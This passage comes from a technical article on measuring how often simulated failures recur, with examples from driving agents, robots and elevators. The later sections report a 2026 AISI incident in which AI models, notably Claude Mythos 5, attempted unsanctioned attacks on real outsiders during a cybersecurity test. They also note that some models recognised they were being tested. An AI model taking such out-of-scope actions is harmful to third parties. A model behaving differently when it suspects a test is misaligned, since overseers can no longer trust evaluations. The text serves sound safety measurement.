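5. After an accepted cut, cut again. After a rejected one, put part of the test back. Stop when the next cut would be smaller than one element.

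If the target failure occurs in $a$ of 30 runs of the original and $b$ of 30 runs of the shortened test, "frequent enough" means that

$$\frac{a/(30-a)}{b/(30-b)} \le 1.68$$

If the original test shows a failure in 9 of 30 runs, the shortened test must show it in at least 7 of 30. A cut that leaves the true failure rate at 30% passes about 84% of the time, and a cut that lowers the rate to 20% still passes about 39% of the time.

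Valle and colleagues judge similarity by applying the Mann-Whitney test to features of the failures. The test compares the ranks of two sets of measurements, and they accept the cut if it finds no significant difference at the 5% level. A nonsignificant result is weak evidence of similarity when failures are few. With three failures on each side, the exact two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10, so the check passes whatever the failures look like. They acknowledge that the comparison has little power in such cases.

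Thirty runs per cut take a long time, so a faster variant checks most cuts with one run and postpones the 30-run check. If that check fails, the variant returns to an earlier version of the test. A third variant adds natural starting points, such as moments when all elevators stand still with their doors open.

### Elevators, a rover and a robot arm

The experiments covered three systems with different sources of randomness. The first was a program from the elevator manufacturer Orona that decides which elevator answers each call. Its genetic algorithm makes random choices, but the simulator is deterministic. Each test was a full day of real traffic with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. The second was the Leo Rover, a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers around copies of Formula 1 circuits. Its results vary with the simulator's physics, the timing of camera images and delays in communication.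 The third was a simulated robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, which turns random noise into movements.

The faster version took less time than the basic one in most of the 14 cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only six. The table shows average results for the third version with 30 runs per check. For the robot arm, the table covers the three long tasks.

| System | Time to failure removed | Runs that reproduce the target failure | Time to shorten one test |
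|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 83–96% | 95–100% | 1.7–3.6 hours |
| Rover | 60–84% | 93–100% | 3.3–6.8 hours |
| Robot arm | 93% | 75–99% | 5–10 minutes |

Using fewer runs per check saved time but could produce worse tests. On one rover circuit, tests shortened with 10 runs per check reproduced the failure in only 56% of runs, compared with 100% for tests shortened with 30. Using 40 runs per check took the most time in every case and brought no consistent benefit.

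The shortened tests reproduced the target failure more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that shorter runs vary less because each extra step is another chance for randomness to change the outcome.

A second reason is probably that a shortened rover test starts from a position and heading the rover reached on its way to a failure, so any bad luck that brought it there is now part of the starting state. Suppose 35% of runs of scenario S reach a point where the other car is dangerously close, and 80% of runs from that point end in a collision. A test that starts there reproduces the collision in 80% of runs, but only 28% of runs of S end that way (0.35 × 0.80). The short test is better for debugging, but its rate is a poor guide to how often the original situation ends in a crash. An archive should keep both tests and record a separate rate for each.

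### Could the shortest test be a lucky one?

Test reduction tries many cuts and keeps those that pass the frequency check, so it can favor lucky results just as a search does. If three cuts each lower a failure's rate from 30% to 20%, the chance that at least one passes is about 78%. The runs used to accept that cut would then overstate how often the shortened test fails.

Valle and colleagues guard against part of this. The basic version checks every cut with 30 runs, and the faster versions can undo a cut that passed its single run by luck. They also repeated the whole reduction ten times per test in the main experiments. But they don't describe a separate set of runs for the finished test. The published rates are also consistent with batches of 30 runs, the same size as the checks. For example, four batches of 30 out of 30 and one of 29 out of 30 would give an average of 99.33% over five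 reductions. The rates may therefore come from the same runs that were used to decide whether to accept the test.

Luck is unlikely to explain the main finding, though. A test that truly fails in 80% of runs would fail in all 30 only about 0.1% of the time, and many of the reported rates were at or near 100%. In the robot arm experiments that varied the number of runs per check, neither the 30-run checks nor their equivalents rejected any cuts, so they could not have selected for lucky ones. The risk is greater for failures that remain rare after shortening. Running the finished test another 30 times, only to measure its failure rate, would remove the bias and take little time compared with the reduction.

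### Asking a second simulator

A failure can recur on every rerun and still be an artifact of the simulator. One way to check is to run the test in another simulator. Digital siblings, a framework by Biagiola and colleagues, searches for tests separately in two simulators and places each simulator's tests in a grid by features of the road. It then reruns each simulator's tests in the other and merges the two grids, giving priority to tests with the same result in both. The merged grid predicted failures in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a particular vehicle, better than either simulator alone.

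In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) compared simulators during the search itself. Their method, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators and favors roads where the car strays far from the center of its lane in both, by similar distances. They tested three lane-keeping neural networks with pairs of simulators drawn from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. They called a failure valid only if the car also failed in all five reruns in each simulator that the search hadn't used.

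On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. Part of the gap arises because MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, while failures from a single simulator had to recur in two more. If 70% of failures recurred in each additional simulator independently, 49% would recur in both, close to the observed 47%. Searching in one simulator found more failures in total, and in some cases about as many valid ones.

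The best pair of simulators depended on the driving network. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for one network and 98% for another, but only 25% for the third. An engineer who chose that pair based on the first two networks would have been badly misled about the third.

A failure that appears in only one simulator is not necessarily invalid. Simulators differ in physics and graphics, and the one that shows the failure may be the most realistic in the respect that matters. BeamNG models how a car's body deforms, for example, while Udacity and Donkey treat it as rigid. If a network loses the lane only under BeamNG's lighting, it may also lose it under similar lighting on a real road. A failure that appears in two simulators can also be misleading, because they may share a flaw. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine, so a failure in both is weaker evidence than a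 failure in two unrelated simulators.

Requiring five failures out of five also removes failures that depend on chance. A test that fails in 90% of runs in the third simulator meets this requirement 59% of the time, and one that fails in 30%, like scenario S, meets it about 0.2% of the time. An archive loses less if it keeps every confirmed failure and records how often it recurred in each simulator, for example in four of five runs in BeamNG and none of five in Udacity. An engineer can then investigate the disagreement, which may reveal a bug in a simulator or a condition that only one of them models.

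## Reporting a failure as a rate

A report should give the number of fresh runs in which the failure recurred, as $k$ of $n$, and the range of true rates that fit this count. For example, "four failures in five reruns" is more informative than "the agent fails in this scenario", but true rates from 38% to 96% all fit that result reasonably well.

### Counts and intervals

The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate that range. It contains every rate $p$ for which the observed share $\hat p = k/n$ lies within 1.96 standard deviations of $p$:

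$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Over many experiments, about 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. For 3 failures in 10 runs, the interval is about 11% to 60%. Ten reruns are therefore too few to distinguish scenario S, the invented cut-in with a 30% collision rate, from a test case that fails one time in eight. With 30 failures in 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 22% to 40%.

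A failure rate should not include the run that first produced the failure. The test case is in the archive only because that run failed, so counting the run adds a guaranteed failure. Suppose the true rate is 1% and an engineer makes nine fresh runs. With the original run included, the expected share of failures is (1 + 0.09)/10, or about 11%. Even with 99 fresh runs, it is about 2%, twice the true rate.

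Picking the worst test case after the reruns causes a similar error. If 1,000 test cases each fail in 30% of runs and each is rerun ten times, there is about an 80% chance that at least one fails eight or more times. A test case chosen for its high count needs a new set of runs before anyone quotes its rate.

If the failure never recurs in $n$ runs, the upper limit on its rate is the value of $p$ that would still give $n$ clean runs 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives about $3/n$ for small $p$, so after a hundred clean runs the rate could still be as high as about 3%. For ten runs the approximation is rough, giving 30% where the exact limit is 26%.

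The same equation gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a test needs 9 runs if the failure rate is 30%, 59 if it is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%. For a rate of 0.1% and a 99.9% chance of seeing the failure, *ProbTest* gives just under 7,000 runs. Several of the driving studies use ten reruns, which would miss a failure with a 5% rate about 60% of the time.

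### What to report about a whole archive

The table shows a report on an invented archive of 1,000 failures of a driving agent.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Coverage recorded by the search | 1,000 of 2,500 cells (40%) |
| Coverage after correction | 430 of 2,500 cells (17%), filed by median |
| Fresh runs that ended in the entry's own cell | 35% on average, below 5% for 210 entries |
| Fresh runs per entry | 10, without the discovery run |
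| Unfinished runs | 120 of 10,000, listed separately |
| Definition of recurrence | collision with another vehicle at any speed |
| Seeds | new for every run, none from the search |
| Simulator and computer | version, physics step, number of parallel simulations, graphics card |
| Agent | exact model version and settings |

The share of an entry's fresh runs that end in its own cell measures how stable the entry is. Coverage after correction, which is computed by refiling every entry by its fresh runs, doesn't measure this, because an entry can keep its cell even when most of its runs end elsewhere. The share can be well below the recurrence rate (15% against 30% in scenario S), so readers need both numbers and their definitions.

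The simulator version matters because releases introduce and fix bugs. The collision-detection bug that Osikowicz and colleagues mention is in CARLA 0.9.15, so collision counts from that version may not match those from a later release.

Flageat and Cully do not count the correction runs toward a search method's budget, because those runs only measure the result. This is fair if every method gets the same correction. A report should still state how many there were, since anyone who repeats the work has to make them too.

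### What 1,000 entries cost

The next table gives the machine time for rerunning 1,000 entries on one computer. The last column uses 5.6 minutes per run, the average that Amini and colleagues measured for the Pylot driving system.

| Fresh runs per entry | Total runs | At 30 seconds each | At 5.6 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8 hours | 4 days |
| 10 | 10,000 | 3.5 days | 39 days |
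| 59 | 59,000 | 20 days | 229 days |
| 299 | 299,000 | 104 days | 3.2 years |

Even one run per entry is enough to estimate the archive's average recurrence rate to within about three percentage points, but it provides almost no information about any single entry.

Most entries don't need 299 runs, so the engineer can work in stages:

1. Run every entry 10 times.
2. Run the entries with no recurrence another 49 times, for a total of 59.
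3. Run those that still have no recurrence another 240 times, for a total of 299.

Suppose 400 entries fail in 90% of runs, 300 in 30% and 300 in 1%. Stage 1 takes 10,000 runs and leaves about 280 entries whose failures have not recurred. Stage 2 takes about 13,700 runs and leaves 166 such entries, and stage 3 takes about 39,800 more. The total is about 63,500 runs, 79% fewer than running every entry 299 times. If only the most severe tenth of the remaining entries went on to stage 3, the total would be about 28,000.

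However, stopping early distorts the estimated rates. About 29 of the 300 rarest failures will recur in stage 1 by chance and appear to have a rate of at least 10%. To avoid this, the engineer can use the early stages only to decide what to run next, and estimate the rate from a separate block of runs. Adding 20 runs for each entry that recurs in stage 1 and 100 for each that recurs in stage 2 brings the total to about 89,000 runs, still 70% below the full number. Entries that reach stage 3 can use its 240 runs for the estimate.

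### Comparing agents and search tools

An illusory archive is the archive as the search recorded it, and its counts can make two equally unreliable agents look very different. Agent A is the earlier example of pure chance, with about 100 recorded failures scattered over about 89 cells. Agent B is run on the same 10,000 test cases and fails in exactly the same 100 every time, all within five cells. A seems to have many more kinds of weakness, but only about one of its failures recurs on a rerun, while all of B's do.

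Comparing an old and a new version of an agent on the old version's archive is misleading, because the old version failed on every entry by definition. If the average recurrence rate is 40%, a new version with exactly the same behavior will fail on only about 40% of the entries and appear to have fixed the other 60%. A fair comparison requires fresh runs of both versions. With one run of each version on 1,000 entries, a real fall from 40% to 30% would be about 4.7 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance.

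That comparison still favors the new version, because the test cases in the archive were chosen because the old version failed them. The new version may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. It would be fairer to search for failures of each version with the same budget, then run both versions on both archives.

Comparing search tools by the number of failures they report raises the same difficulty. Suppose an agent fails 90% of the time on one in every 200 test cases and 1% of the time on the rest. Two tools each get 10,000 runs. The first runs 10,000 test cases once each and reports about 145 failures. The second runs 9,000 test cases once each, records about 130 failures, uses its last 1,000 runs to discard those that don't recur reliably, and reports the remaining 40 or so. The first tool reports about 3.6 times as many failures, but only about 45 of them are reliable, and the other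 100 happened by chance.

In the drone-swarm experiment by Engebraaten and colleagues, refiling likewise erased the single-run search's lead over the five-run search. A comparison of tools should therefore use corrected archives and the same number of fresh runs per entry. It should also count failures above several recurrence rates, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, because the tools' ranking can depend on the cutoff.

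### Replaying an incident from July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, has reported a single incident as a set of rates. In July 2026, it was testing language models on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and some safety filters disabled. Some models acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise. In the most severe case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

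The failures in the original test can already be stated as a rate. AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5. If both use the same definition, the other models took such actions in one of their 79 runs, so the overall rate of 8% combines 21% for Mythos 5 with about 1% for the other models.

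The Wilson interval for Mythos 5 is 11% to 35%. Excluding one run as the discovery run lowers the estimate slightly, to eight of 42 (19%). The adjustment is small because the count covers every run of the challenge, whereas an archive entry starts from one failed run.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most severe run from just before a decisive step, giving the model a written summary of its work up to that point. Another program invented the results of the model's further actions, so nothing reached the internet. They first edited the summary to remove wording that wrongly described real people as part of a simulation. Then they varied the number of clarifications, such as statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, from 0 to 16 in steps of two. They ran 25 replays at each of the nine levels,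 or 225 for each of ten models.

The models continued the attack in 42% of the 2,250 replays. That average depends on which models and levels the researchers chose, and rates differed widely between conditions. Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications (interval 87% to 100%). When the summary also told it explicitly not to attack, it continued in three of another 25 (interval 4% to 30%).

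Claude Opus 5.5 never continued in 225 replays, so by the $3/n$ rule the upper bound on its average rate over the nine levels is about 1.3%. Each level had only 25 replays, and the upper bound for any single level is about 11%.

The definition of continuing included preparing a harmful action as well as attempting or completing one, so a stricter definition would give the same or lower rates. Another language model sorted the replays. The researchers also asked the models about the situation separately. With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it kept attacking in the replays, so asking an agent about its behavior is a poor substitute for rerunning it.

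The 100% from the replays is consistent with the 21% from the original runs. The replays began when the attack was already under way, so they measure how often the model continued it. Like a shortened test, they start from a state that most full runs may never reach.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models on 100 other simulated cybersecurity scenarios to test whether the behavior was limited to this incident. The table shows how often each model attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider.

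| Model | Runs | Attempted the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Five runs of each of 100 scenarios provide less information than runs of 500 different scenarios, because runs of the same scenario tend to end alike. With $m$ scenarios, $R$ runs of each and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same scenario, the variance of the estimated rate is

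$$\frac{p(1-p)}{mR}\,\bigl[1 + (R-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The margin of error on Mythos 5's 60% is about 4 percentage points if the runs are independent and about 10 if each scenario always ends the same way. The upper limit on GPT-5.5's 0% is 0.6% in the first case and 3% in the second.

Opus 4.8 also reached the limit on how much text it can process before the planned end in 153 of its 200 runs. Counting such runs as passes may make the model look safer than it is, and Järviniemi and colleagues expect that longer runs could raise its 8% failure rate.

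### Rare behavior and small samples

For rare behavior, the choice of denominator can matter more than the width of the interval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages and found no further case as severe.

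Three incidents in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but the wider search included many transcripts from ordinary evaluations and training. All four incidents occurred in evaluations from one outside partner that were connected to the internet by mistake. The number of runs under those conditions would be a better denominator. A scan can also miss incidents, as the first one did, so its count is a lower limit.

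Few teams can afford millions of runs of one test. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) mentions evaluations that take hundreds of millions of tokens, so unnecessary runs are expensive. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents a method that keeps sampling where an estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. It samples more cautiously as measured performance approaches zero, because a few rare successes matter most there.

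Pilditch tried the method on an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each. Across nine settings, the method removed 57% to 97% of the runs, and the overall conclusions matched those of the full evaluation. Removing 97% leaves about 60 of 2,000 runs, fewer than one per item. That may be enough for an overall score, but it can't provide a recurrence rate for each entry in an archive.

Another way to save runs is to split a rare failure into two more common steps:

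$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{risky state}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{risky state})$$

Suppose an agent reaches a risky state in 2% of runs and fails in half of those, for an overall failure rate of 1%. On average, 500 full runs produce five failures, and the standard error is about 44% of the rate. The same runs reach the risky state about ten times. Replaying each of those states ten times lowers the standard error to about 33% of the rate, provided the states are equally dangerous. The replays are also shorter than full runs.

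AISI's replays measured only the second factor, and only from one edited state. Estimating the overall rate would also require the share of full runs that reach such a state.

### When a failure doesn't recur

A failure that never recurs may be a rare event, a fault in the simulator, or the behavior of an agent that has since changed. Clean reruns alone can't tell these apart. Thirty of them practically rule out a rate of 30%, but they are unsurprising for a rate of 1% and also for either of the other explanations. The following checks help:

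| Check | Rare event | Simulator fault | Changed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log or video of the original run | plausible throughout | may show impossible motion or a false collision report | plausible throughout |
| Many fresh runs of the original agent | recurs occasionally | may recur only with one simulator version or under heavy load | recurs at the old rate |
| The same number of runs of the current agent | about the same low rate | depends on the simulator in the same way | clearly different rate |
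| Test in an unrelated simulator | may recur | usually doesn't recur | recurs only with the original agent |

Checking the log takes the least effort because it needs no new runs. If the simulator reported a collision, an engineer can calculate from the recorded positions whether the cars touched. In one of the flaky MetaDrive scenarios that Osikowicz and colleagues inspected, the car stayed in the middle lane and finished safely in some runs, but moved to the right lane and hit the sidewalk in others. Both kinds of run looked like ordinary driving, so a rerun of that scenario that finished safely would be no reason to blame the simulator.

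A team can easily detect that an agent has changed if it has kept the original version and the failure was fairly common. Suppose the original version fails in 12 of 40 fresh runs and the current one in none of 40. If both had the same failure rate, the chance of all 12 failures coming from the original version would be about 1 in 10,000. The comparison has little power when the failure is rare, since one failure in 50 runs against none in 50 is weak evidence of a change. If a provider has withdrawn the original model, the team may never find out whether the agent changed.

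A lower rate in the current version doesn't always mean the agent has become safer. In the 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models considered this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether those models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not match its behavior on a real network.

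If the checks are inconclusive, the archive should keep the entry with its count (such as 0 of 299), the upper limit on the failure rate (about 1%), and the cause marked as unknown. An engineer who later sees a similar failure can add to that record instead of starting again.
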